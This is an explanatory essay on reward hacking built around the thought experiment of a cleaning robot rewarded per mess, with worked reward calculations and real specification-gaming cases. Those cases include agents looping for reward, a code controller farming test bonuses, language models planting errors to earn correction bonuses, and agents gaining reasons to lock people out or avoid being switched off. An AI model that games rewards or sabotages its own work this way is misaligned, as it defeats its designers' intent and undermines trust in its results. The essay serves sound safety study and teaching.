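# The cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up

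## The robot in the 2016 paper and its 1995 forerunner

The cleaning robot that makes messes is a thought experiment about badly chosen rewards. A designer wants a clean office and gives a robot points for every mess it cleans up. The robot learns to spill things, because each spill gives it another mess to clean. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a long paper on accidents in machine learning, describes the idea in one sentence. Two textbook authors had published a similar example in 1995.

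The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number from the reward function, a rule written by the designer. Training produces a policy, a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. Training pushes the policy toward whatever brings the most reward over time, so the agent can learn to take an action that brings no reward now if it leads to reward later. The designer's wishes affect training only through the reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates the job of building algorithms that find high reward from the job of writing rewards that capture the outcome the designer intended. If a robot spills coffee to get more reward, its learning algorithm works well but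 its reward function is badly designed.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind, but the system they built for it produced harmful results they didn't expect. They identify five research problems and illustrate each with the same fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because cleaning is faster that way (negative side effects). It has to treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone without a human checking every decision (scalable oversight). It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration). It carries habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift). It also gets high reward in a way that satisfies the reward function but defeats the designer's purpose (reward hacking).

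"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" introduces reward hacking in its overview with a robot that disables its own vision, covers messes with something it can't see through, or hides from the people who would tell it about new ones. The mess-making case appears only later, in the section on reward hacking, where a robot rewarded for cleaning messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The paper gives no calculation, experiment or citation for this remark.

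That section gives two other bad rewards for the same robot. If it earns reward for not seeing any messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for using cleaning supplies, on the theory that a robot that uses a lot of bleach must be cleaning a lot, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

These tricks work in different ways. Suppose the designer fits the office with perfect sensors that the robot can't switch off or cover. The robot then gains nothing by closing its eyes, and rewarding it for seeing no messes becomes a decent way to reward a clean room. But the robot still pours bleach down the drain and makes messes, because neither trick depends on anyone being wrong about the state of the office. Both exploit a reward that is given for the wrong thing. Closing its eyes corrupts the robot's perception, which comes close to reward tampering, the term for raising reward by interfering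 with the sensors, code or people that produce it.

The robot that makes messes is even stranger than the one that pours bleach down the drain, because it actually does the work it is rewarded for. Pouring bleach down the drain cleans nothing, but an auditor checking the mess-making robot's points would find that it earned each one by properly cleaning up a real mess.

### Six sources of reward hacking

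Amodei and colleagues list six ways in which reward hacking can arise:

- Partially observed goals. The robot can only confirm that the office is clean through imperfect perception, so designers fall back on rewarding what it perceives.
- Complicated systems. Longer programs have more bugs, and in the same way a more complex agent with more strategies open to it is more likely to have some workable hack.
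- Abstract rewards. A reward that refers to an abstract concept may need a neural network to recognise that concept, and unusual inputs can fool the network.
- Goodhart's law, an idea from economics. A measure that tracks the goal under ordinary circumstances stops tracking it once a system optimises the measure hard. The bleach is their example.
- Feedback loops. Part of the objective amplifies itself, as when an ad system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular still.
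- Environmental embedding. Some physical thing, a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't assign the mess-making robot to any of its six sources of reward hacking, but Goodhart's law seems the best fit. In an ordinary office, people make the messes, and the robot has no influence over how many there are. Under that condition, the number of messes cleaned is quite a good guide to how clean the office is, because a robot with a higher count has left fewer on the floor. The designer probably never wrote the condition down. A robot that can tip over a bin can break it, raising the count without making the office any cleaner. Whether this happens also depends on how hard the system optimises. A weak learner that never discovers spilling would just clean, and its designer would see nothing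 wrong with the reward. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that a very good algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one misses.

Goodhart's law fits the robot's behavior better than feedback loops do. The robot repeats a cycle, but nothing in the cycle amplifies itself, since the tenth spill brings the same reward as the first. The distinction matters little, because Amodei and colleagues also describe feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law. Partially observed goals help to explain why a designer would reward the robot for each mess it cleans, because counting cleaned messes is easier than judging how clean a room is.

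### The footnote and the code

Russell and Norvig had made that last point twenty-one years earlier in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The chapter discusses how an outside observer should score an agent, using a standard they call a performance measure. This differs slightly from a reward function in that the agent need not know it. Their example is a machine that vacuums a dirty floor. One plausible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A more sophisticated one includes electricity use and noise, and a third gives the highest marks to an agent that also finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend.

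In a footnote in their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig warn that "you often get what you ask for". If a designer measures success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, quickly clean it up, and score well. The designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

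In a later edition of the chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, the warning has moved into the main text. The agent now cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor, and cleans it up again, instead of fetching more from outside. It can do this forever with one bagful. The "clever agent" of 1995 has also become a "rational agent". This is a stronger statement, because the book defines a rational agent as one that picks the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, so dumping the dirt is correct behaviour under that measure. The advice that follows is to score what one wants in the environment, for instance one point for each clean square at each time step, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

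The 1995 chapter ends with an exercise that uses the kind of score the footnote warns about. Students build a simulated vacuum world in which the agent earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses 1 point per action, and loses 1,000 if it turns itself off away from its home square. The book's accompanying code uses the same scoring, in a file titled *The Vacuum World*. Readers of the footnote might expect the best agents in this world to cheat.

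Agents in the vacuum-world exercise cannot put dirt back. They have five actions: go forward, turn right, turn left, suck up dirt, and turn off. The code lists four because it combines the two turns. The vacuum world is a special case of a more general grid world, defined in *grid-env.lisp*, where agents can grab and release objects, but the vacuum world replaces that list of actions with its own. In Debian's *basic-env.lisp* (2002), a packaged copy of the simulator's core, the program carries out an action only if the world's list contains it, so an agent that tried to release its dirt would have done nothing.

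The code has another safeguard, which may well be accidental. The scoring function counts the pieces of dirt inside the machine, not the number of times the agent has sucked up dirt. An agent that somehow dumped a piece and sucked it up again would have lost two points, one for each step. Bringing in fresh dirt from outside, as in the footnote, would have got around this safeguard, but the grid has walls around its edge and no outside. With the default settings (an eight-by-eight grid and a one-in-four chance of dirt on each free square), a run starts with about nine pieces of dirt, so the agent can earn at most about 900 points.

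The later edition's simulated world is also safe, because it scores clean squares and allows only the actions Left, Right and Suck. One variant in the book's online exercises lets the agent make a mess. In the "Murphy's law" problem from aimacode's *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, Suck goes wrong a quarter of the time, leaving a dirty square dirty or depositing dirt on a clean one. The exercise builds on the clean-square score, so the agent gains nothing by dirtying a clean square. Under the 1995 score, an agent could profit by staying on one square and sucking repeatedly. It would need an average of four tries to make a piece of dirt and one and a third to remove it, so it would gain 100 points for about every five it lost.

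Lecturers still use the example. The slides for University of Washington's *Agents and environments* present the dump-and-clean loop as a problem with awarding one point per square cleaned, and include the question of whether a large penalty for dumping would fix it. Drake University's *Intelligent Agents and Environments* contrasts measuring how much cleaning the agent does with measuring how clean the floor is. It is hard to tell whether Amodei and colleagues had the textbook in mind, because their sentence cites nobody, but the idea was standard teaching material by 2016.

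### One designer's blunder?

All these mess-makers are hypothetical, unlike most of the examples researchers discuss as specification gaming. That term covers the same behaviour as reward hacking, but for any stated objective. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of things systems have done, drawing on earlier lists and contributions from other researchers. In one, a robotic arm that was rewarded for the height of a Lego block's underside flipped the block over instead of stacking it. An invented robot can help explain a mechanism, but it is not evidence that the mechanism operates in practice.

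It also invites the reply that nobody competent would write such a reward. Amodei and colleagues anticipate this. On the view they describe, instances of reward hacking have little in common, each one reflects a failure by an individual designer, and the remedy is to choose a better objective next time. The mess-maker looks like a good case for that view, since Russell and Norvig repaired the reward in a sentence. Amodei and colleagues answer that wrong objectives come from general causes, such as goals the agent can only partly observe, which make the right objective hard to choose. Work on those causes could then help with many designs at once. (They offer a range of remedies, from capping the reward to planting trip wires, and call them preliminary.)

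The vacuum-world code supports Amodei and colleagues' answer better than anything in their own section does. Russell and Norvig knew about the trap but still scored by the piece, which caused no problem because nothing in their grid could make dirt. The same scoring would reward an office robot with arms for making spills. So whether 100 points per piece is a blunder depends on what the agent can do, which a designer can easily check for an agent with four actions but not for a robot working in an office. The sceptic is still partly right, since a designer could make this mistake and catch it in the first week of testing. Amodei and colleagues concede that in relatively simple systems such problems may not occur, or that developers can correct them without much harm.

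Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue instead that the framing focuses too much on what the developer intended and how much control the developer has over the reward, the training and the agent's impact. They compare three of the five problems with real cases. For safe exploration, they use the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but the official investigators attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review how the human safety drivers behaved, but rarely did. From cases like this, Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should test their categories against real failures and stop assuming that the designer means well or is the only person whose wishes count.

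Reward hacking is not among the three problems they re-examine, so they don't criticize the mess-making robot directly. It is still the sort of example they distrust, with an invented machine, one well-meaning designer, and nobody else in the office. In a real office, somebody would have decided to reward the robot for each mess it cleaned, perhaps because messes were easy to count, and other people would have watched it tip over bins and either had the authority to stop it or not. But the criticism doesn't address the incentive, because a reward that encourages spills does so whoever wrote it and however good their intentions were.

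## Why a per-mess reward pays for making messes, and what other rewards do

In a simple model, a room is either clean or dirty, and a robot acts once per time step. Cleaning the dirty room earns a reward of 1 and takes effort c. Dumping dirt in the clean room earns nothing and takes effort d. Effort is subtracted from reward. Waiting takes no effort, and dirt appears only when the robot dumps it. This is a per-mess reward, with no penalty when a mess appears. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

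Suppose the room is clean. Dumping costs d now and lets the robot clean at the next step for 1 − c, which is worth γ(1 − c) today. So dumping pays exactly when

d < γ(1 − c).

When the robot dumps out a mess and cleans it up, the room ends up as clean as it started. If doing this earns a net reward once, it does so every time, and the best policy is to repeat it forever.

If c = d = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.81, far above d. Starting from a dirty room, cleaning once and stopping is worth 0.9. Let V be the value of cleaning and dumping forever. After two steps the robot is back in a dirty room, with all later rewards multiplied by 0.81, so V = 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81V. That gives V = 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26, nearly five times the value of cleaning once. Dumping is worthwhile even for a robot that discounts future rewards heavily. With the same c and d, any γ above about 0.11 is enough,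 though a robot trained only on immediate reward would never dump.

Real offices also get dirty without the robot's help. Say a clean room becomes dirty with probability p during each step the robot waits. Waiting now has some value, because a mess may turn up for free. If the robot never dumps, the clean room is worth γ times the average of the two rooms' values, weighted by p and 1 − p, and the dirty room is worth 1 − c plus γ times the clean room's value. Solving these two equations and comparing waiting with dumping lowers the threshold to

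γ(1 − p)(1 − c) / (1 + γp).

With the same c and γ, the threshold is 0.67 at p = 0.1 and 0.28 at p = 0.5. It falls below the 0.1 cost of dumping only when p is above about 0.79. The incentive to dump is strongest in a quiet office, where a robot that only cleaned would have little to do.

### Rewarding a clean room

Russell and Norvig advised rewarding a clean floor. Here, that means giving the robot 1 for every time step that ends with the room clean. The dump-and-clean loop is still worth 4.26, because the robot gets 1 on every other step and uses the same effort as before. But cleaning once and stopping now gives it 0.9 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 9.9. Dumping always lowers the total, even if it takes no effort, because the robot loses that step's reward.

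This reward creates a different problem when other people use the room, because it gives the robot a reason to lock them out. If people dirty the room with probability 0.1 per waiting step, a robot that starts in a clean room can expect a total reward of 9, or 10 if it could lock the door. At a probability of 0.5, it can expect about 6.2, or 10 with the door locked, so the robot gains more from locking people out when they dirty the room more often. A robot rewarded per mess has no reason to lock people out, since they make messes it would otherwise have to dump itself.

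The robot can also gain by covering the sensor so that the room always registers as clean. This earns it 10 minus the effort of covering the sensor. In the room where no dirt arrives by itself, this beats cleaning only if it takes less than 0.1 of effort. At p = 0.1, it is worth up to 1 of effort, because covering the sensor once replaces all the cleaning the robot would otherwise have to do.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out another drawback of rewarding every state in which a task is complete. The agent keeps receiving reward after the work is done, which gives it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In the example, a robot rewarded this way would lose 10 in reward if it were switched off in the clean room. The mess-making robot has a similar but weaker reason, since it would lose about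 3.74.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra reward to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. The per-mess reward looks like a natural hint of this kind for a robot whose real task is a clean room. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to a new state s′ add

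F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this addition does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the scores. They also showed that any other added reward for transitions may produce suboptimal policies, unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) proves the theorem by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best achievable value, which gives the same equation for the shaped task. Klassen adds that shaping lowers every policy's value from state s by Φ(s). The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

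Adding up the extra reward over time shows the same thing. Each step adds the discounted score of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. If the scores are bounded, everything cancels except the starting score, so the total is −Φ(s₀).

If the clean room scores 1 and the dirty room 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning earns a shaping reward of 0.9, each step of waiting in the clean room earns −0.1, and dumping earns −1. A robot that starts in the dirty room, cleans once and stops earns 0.9, then loses 0.1 at every later step, and those losses add up to 0.9 after discounting. A robot that alternates between cleaning and dumping earns 0.9 each time it cleans and loses 1 a step later, which is also worth 0.9 after discounting. Both robots therefore total 0, the same as a robot that never moves.

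*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common overstatement of this result: single steps around a loop can still bring positive shaping reward, as cleaning does here, but the agent can't raise its total by going around the loop. Tasks that end need one more condition, because no later step cancels the last state's score. If the robot's shift ends after three steps, finishing in a clean room leaves it with 0.729 of extra reward. The usual convention is to set the score to 0 wherever the task ends.

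Shaping alone gives the robot no reason to clean, though. With a penalty for effort, doing nothing is worth 0, cleaning once is worth −0.1 and looping is worth −1, so the best policy is to do nothing. The designer still needs a task reward, and it has to be a good one because, by the theorem, shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal. After shaping is added, cleaning once (9.9) still beats looping (4.26) under the clean-room reward, but looping (4.26) still beats cleaning once (0.9) under the per-mess reward.

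Designers of systems built on language models face the same choice. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on software that decides what a language model should do next, proves that rewarding actions such as checking or revising can change which policy is best, and so favour unnecessary steps, while potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Charges and caps

A simpler fix keeps the per-mess reward and penalizes the robot for each new mess. With the values above, any penalty over 0.71 makes dumping unprofitable. With a penalty of 1, the loop is worth −0.47 and cleaning once is still worth 0.9. This fix works as long as the designer can detect every mess.

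If the penalty applies to every mess, however, the robot is also penalized for messes other people make. It loses 1 when a visitor spills something and gets back 0.81 by cleaning up at the next step. Each spill leaves it 0.19 worse off, so it gains by keeping visitors out. The clean-room reward has the same problem because the two rewards are closely related. At γ = 0.9, earning 1 whenever the room becomes clean and losing 1 whenever it becomes dirty adds up, before effort, to one tenth of the clean-room reward, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state.

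Penalizing the robot only for its own messes removes its reason to lock the door, but now each spill by a visitor is worth 0.81 to it. To get visitors to make more messes, it could move the bin somewhere inconvenient or leave a full cup at the edge of a desk.

In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues list capping the reward as one remedy and note that the cap may need to apply to the total rather than to each time step. In the room example, the loop never earns more than 1 in any step, so a per-step cap of 1 changes nothing. A per-step cap of 0.5 makes all cleaning less rewarding, but the loop still earns more, 1.63 versus 0.4. A lifetime cap of 1 stops the loop, because the robot has no reason to dump after cleaning once, but it also has no reason to clean the next real mess. A cap of three messes a day would keep it working, but on a day with only one real mess, the robot would make the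 other two itself.

The totals below start from a dirty room and include effort.

| Reward | Do nothing | Clean once and stop | Clean and dump forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-mess | 0 | 0.9 | 4.26 |
| Clean-room | 0 | 9.9 | 4.26 |
| Shaping alone | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Per-mess with a charge of 1 for each new mess | 0 | 0.9 | −0.47 |
| Per-mess, capped at 0.5 per step | 0 | 0.4 | 1.63 |
| Per-mess, capped at 1 in total | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

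Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested related repairs on language models that solve maths problems. They rewarded right answers and also used a second model to score each step of the reasoning, so a longer solution could get a higher reward. The language model learned to add steps that contributed nothing, some of them just a single word or an emoji. This is more like a robot wiping a clean floor than spilling coffee to clean it up, but a reward per unit of work can lead to either behaviour.

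A small model rewarded only for right answers solved 30.6% of problems on the MATH benchmark. With per-step scores added to the reward, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it got worse later. One repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add reward. The other, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's, so the sum is the first step's score, by the same cancellation as in shaping. Accuracy recovered to 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, so most of the benefit came from undoing the harm done by the per-step scores. A flat penalty per step was less reliable, since Gao and colleagues found that it could still favour repetition over a correct solution.

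### Who made the mess?

Penalising the robot for its own messes requires a rule for deciding which messes it made. The 2016 paper discusses this under side effects, where the aim is to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. The naive version compares the room with how it was at the start. Amodei and colleagues warn that such an agent would also resist changes from every other source, including other people. In an office that started clean, this robot would have a reason to stop people from eating lunch. The paper suggests comparing the room instead with how it would have been if the robot had stood still.

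Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested both comparisons in small simulated worlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, although it could reach its goal just as quickly without doing so. In another, an agent is rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt, but penalised for any difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

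This second failure, called offsetting, can lead the robot to make messes again. Suppose the robot whose total reward is capped at 1 also gets a small penalty for every step in which the room differs from how it would be if the robot had never acted. The room would then still be dirty, so the robot is penalized for every step the room stays clean. If the penalty is above 0.01 per step, the robot scores higher by cleaning the room, collecting its reward and dumping the dirt back on the floor than by leaving the room clean.

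As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues favour comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot then receives one penalty for each change it makes and none for visitors' spills, which would have happened anyway. If the penalty is the same for cleaning and dumping, any value between about 0.37 and 0.9 stops the loop under the per-mess reward and still leaves cleaning worthwhile.

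That range depends on how the designer measures change. The 2018 paper's preferred measure is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, which works better for broken vases than for dirt. A robot that dumps dirt can clean it up again, so without discounting, the measure counts the mess as no change.

Delayed effects are also hard to handle. A bucket left in a doorway does no harm until somebody trips over it, and by then both rooms in the comparison contain the bucket. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing. But Lindner and colleagues describe a case where this fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for opening the door, and closing it doesn't cancel the penalty. Lindner and colleagues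 conclude that offsetting is still unsolved, because existing comparisons either discourage all of it or also allow the harmful kind. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as when a robot stops while carrying a heavy box.

The 2016 paper suggests combining several rewards, but whether this works depends on how the designer combines them. Taking the smaller of the per-mess and clean-room totals fails because the loop scores 4.26 on both, while cleaning once scores only 0.9 on one of them. Averaging the two totals works because cleaning once then scores 5.4 and the loop still scores 4.26. The paper also suggests a second agent that searches for situations the robot scores highly and a person would score badly, which should find cases like the loop. A trip wire, such as a watched bin that is easy to tip over, wouldn't change the incentive but would show that the robot had learned to exploit it.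 Amodei and colleagues add that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and misbehave elsewhere.

### When is a proxy reward safe?

All these repairs are proxies, rewards that stand in for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for them. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders, with no tie under either one.

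If we take the clean-room reward as the true one, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the two rank the robot's policies in opposite orders. Under the per-mess reward, repeatedly making and cleaning up messes earns 4.26 and cleaning once earns 0.9. Under the clean-room reward, the loop still earns 4.26, but cleaning once earns 9.9.

But the per-mess reward with a charge of 1 is also hackable, even though its best policy is the right one. It ranks doing nothing (0) above looping (−0.47), while the clean-room reward ranks looping higher. Lowering the charge to 0.9 makes looping worth exactly 0, the same as doing nothing, so the reversal disappears and the proxy is not hackable among these three policies.

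The clean-room reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random, because it can then favor repeatedly making and cleaning messes over cleaning once and stopping. For example, a robot that has a 1% chance of cleaning the dirty room at each step, and stops once it has cleaned, earns about 0.91 under this reward, well below the loop's 4.26. With a penalty of 0.9 for each mess instead, the same robot earns about 0.08 and the loop earns 0.

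Skalse and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the set of policies includes every small variation in the action probabilities around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the finite result, which is that how often the policies take each action in each state must vary in more than one direction.

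The charge of 1 shows how strict the definition is, since no designer would worry that a proxy compares looping with idling wrongly if training ends in neither. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* offers a looser definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse than the base policy on the true reward. Leaving the correlation requirement aside, the loop is a hack if the base policy is to clean once and stop, but an improvement if the base policy is never to clean.

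The 2022 paper recommends limiting which policies are possible, limiting how hard the system optimises, or not relying on reward optimisation. The 1995 vacuum world limited the possible policies by giving its agents no way to put dirt down. If the robot in this room cannot dump dirt, every policy that starts from the dirty room earns exactly eleven times as much under the clean-room reward as under the per-mess reward, so the two rewards rank all policies, including random ones, in the same order.

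## Whether trained AI systems learn to do this

Trained systems have learned to undo their own progress so that they can earn reward for making it again. There is no well-known case of a system doing exactly what the robot does, which is to create a fault and then earn reward for fixing it. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning and notes that researchers seldom document such cases formally, so most circulate as anecdotes.

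### Bicycles, soccer robots and edible offspring

The closest match comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the rest. Riding away made the next rewarded approach possible, just as dumping dirt lets the robot earn more reward for cleaning.

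Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions in which every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point every two steps. With no discounting and no time limit, this eventually earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the same pair of steps loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

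A soccer robot learned a faster version of the loop. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, its designers gave it extra reward for touching the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball, touching it as fast as possible. The robot has to lose contact with the ball before it can earn another touch. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, adds that the robot never tried to score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this only as something a soccer agent might learn.

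Designers have since planned for this kind of loop. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that earned early rewards once it came within 200 metres of its destination. To stop it from collecting these rewards repeatedly near the destination, the designers gave a reward only once for each place, and only while the agent was getting closer. The agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route.

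Something similar happened without a reward function in Polyworld, a simulated world of evolving creatures that Larry Yaeger described in 1994. Creatures needed energy to survive and passed on their genes by mating. In an early version, parents gave up no energy to have a child, but every newborn started with a good supply. Yaeger recalls in *Polyworld Movies* that children became an excellent source of energy. Populations evolved that stayed in one place, mating, killing each other and eating the dead. Yaeger then made parents give up some of their own energy for each child, which works like a penalty for each new mess. Clusters of creatures still formed sometimes, but the static cannibal populations never came back.

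Food may not have been the main reason the creatures stayed put, though. When Yaeger removed the food that a dead creature normally leaves behind, the same kind of colonies still evolved. The main advantage of staying put turned out to be a ready supply of mates. Polyworld did reward creatures for breeding children and eating them, but that reward explains less of the behaviour than the usual accounts suggest.

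The best-known looping agent resembles the cleaning robot less than it first appears to. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

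The game replaces those targets by itself. The boat is like a cleaning robot that stays in a room where other people keep spilling things while the rest of the building gets dirty. A penalty for creating targets would not have changed the boat's behavior, because it never created any.

Krakovna's list includes two less famous cases that are closer to the cleaning robot. An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge learned to make a key reappear by exploiting what may have been a flaw in the software. In a simulated football game, a player who faced only the goalkeeper kicked the ball out of bounds. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which left the player with a clear shot. The player gave up the ball to make scoring easier, much as the robot dirties a clean room so that it can clean it again.

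### Bonuses for fixing code

Software repair seems a likely place for a system to learn to make problems so that it can fix them, since a system that can edit code can also break it. In 2026, two Stanford students tried a reward that nearly encouraged this. They left a code-writing language model unchanged and trained a tiny neural network of about 7,000 parameters to control it. The controller started with a faulty program and chose among eight actions, such as asking for an edit, asking for a new test, running the tests, or stopping.

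The students compared three rewards. The basic one gave 1 for stopping with all the tests passing. The second also subtracted a little for the text generated and the tests run. The third added four bonuses and four penalties meant to encourage careful checking. The controller earned 0.05 for each test that stopped failing, 0.05 for each valid new test, 0.10 for a new test that caught a bug, and 0.02 for running the tests after an edit.

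None of the eight terms penalized the controller when a test started failing, so on paper this was a per-mess reward. A controller could repeatedly break two tests and fix them, receiving 0.10 each time, before any penalties.

The experiment did not show the controller learning to break code so that it could fix it. All five training runs with the extra reward terms ended at a 0% pass rate on 29 held-out problems, compared with about 74% under the basic reward and 78% under the cost-aware one. The controller mostly ran tests to collect the bonuses for them, often until it reached the limit of 20 steps. Running tests made up 31% of its actions, compared with 8% under the cost-aware reward, while stopping fell from 19% to 4%. Edits also became rarer, which is evidence against a cycle of breaking and fixing code.

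Four of the five runs reached pass rates of 80% to 90% early in training, before they collapsed. The students had tried to close one loophole in advance by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the runs still collapsed.

The controller seems to have scored badly even on the faulty reward. It could have collected bonuses until the last step and then stopped, which would have added the basic reward of 1 if the tests passed. The experiment was small, with one set of bonuses and a short training run, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger learner would have found.

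*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in training language models. A model was rewarded separately for correct answers and for good working habits. Its reward for the habits kept rising while its accuracy fell. The paper proposes rewarding the habits only when the answer is correct.

That fix would remove much of the incentive for farming test bonuses, but it wouldn't stop the cleaning robot from making messes. The room is clean at the end of every cycle, so the robot passes any check on the final result. A coding agent that broke a test, repaired it and submitted a correct program would also pass.

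### Rewards for correcting a mistake

A language model can also make a mess to clean up by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. Developers have a good reason to reward corrections. When a version of Google's Gemini model got a second try at problems from the MATH benchmark, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on both tries but didn't improve the change from the first to the second. The model could do just as well by giving its best answer first and not changing it.

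*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method called SCoRe to change this. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. SCoRe rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive number and ideally larger than 1. The total, leaving other penalties aside, is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

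When α is above 1, the first term is negative, so a correct first answer lowers the total. With α = 2, a model gets 2 for answering correctly twice and 3 for answering wrongly and then correctly. A model that already knows the answer therefore gains by getting it wrong first.

The bonus resembles potential-based shaping with one term missing. Full shaping would give a right answer a potential of α and also add α to the reward when the first answer is right. The total would then be r₁ + (1 + α)r₂. Again with α = 2, this gives 4 for two right answers and 3 for a planted error. But it would also strengthen the incentive to answer well the first time and change nothing, which is the behavior SCoRe is designed to prevent.

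Whether planting errors increases a model's reward depends on how training assigns credit. If training credits the bonus only to the second answer, the first answer still earns 1 for being right, so training doesn't reward spoiling it. If training credits the whole total to both answers, it rewards planting an error in the first answer and correcting it in the second.

In SCoRe's first stage, training improves the second answer while a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This is meant to make the two answers less alike, but the penalty also discourages deliberate errors. The second stage trains both answers and still penalizes drifting from a reference model.

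The results show little sign of planted errors. On MATH, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second-answer accuracy reached 64.4%. Widespread sabotage of first answers should have lowered first-answer accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, or two problems, while the share of problems the model corrected on its second answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. Planted errors could produce that pattern, but so could an improved ability to fix mistakes, and a drop of two problems is too small to show which explanation is right.

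A follow-up, *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), uses a finer-grained reward. It rewards a model when its next attempt passes even one more test and penalizes it for additional mistakes. The penalty removes the incentive to break a program on one turn and fix it on the next, but it alone does not remove the incentive to start badly. A program that passes two tests out of ten leaves more room for rewarded improvement than one that passes all ten, so the first attempt needs its own reward.

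A post on the forum LessWrong suggests that chatbots may learn to plant easy mistakes in one message so that they can correct them in the next. Its author compares this to a cousin whose school graded corrections. The cousin got a bad mark for his corrections because his first draft had too few errors, so he planted typos in later essays.

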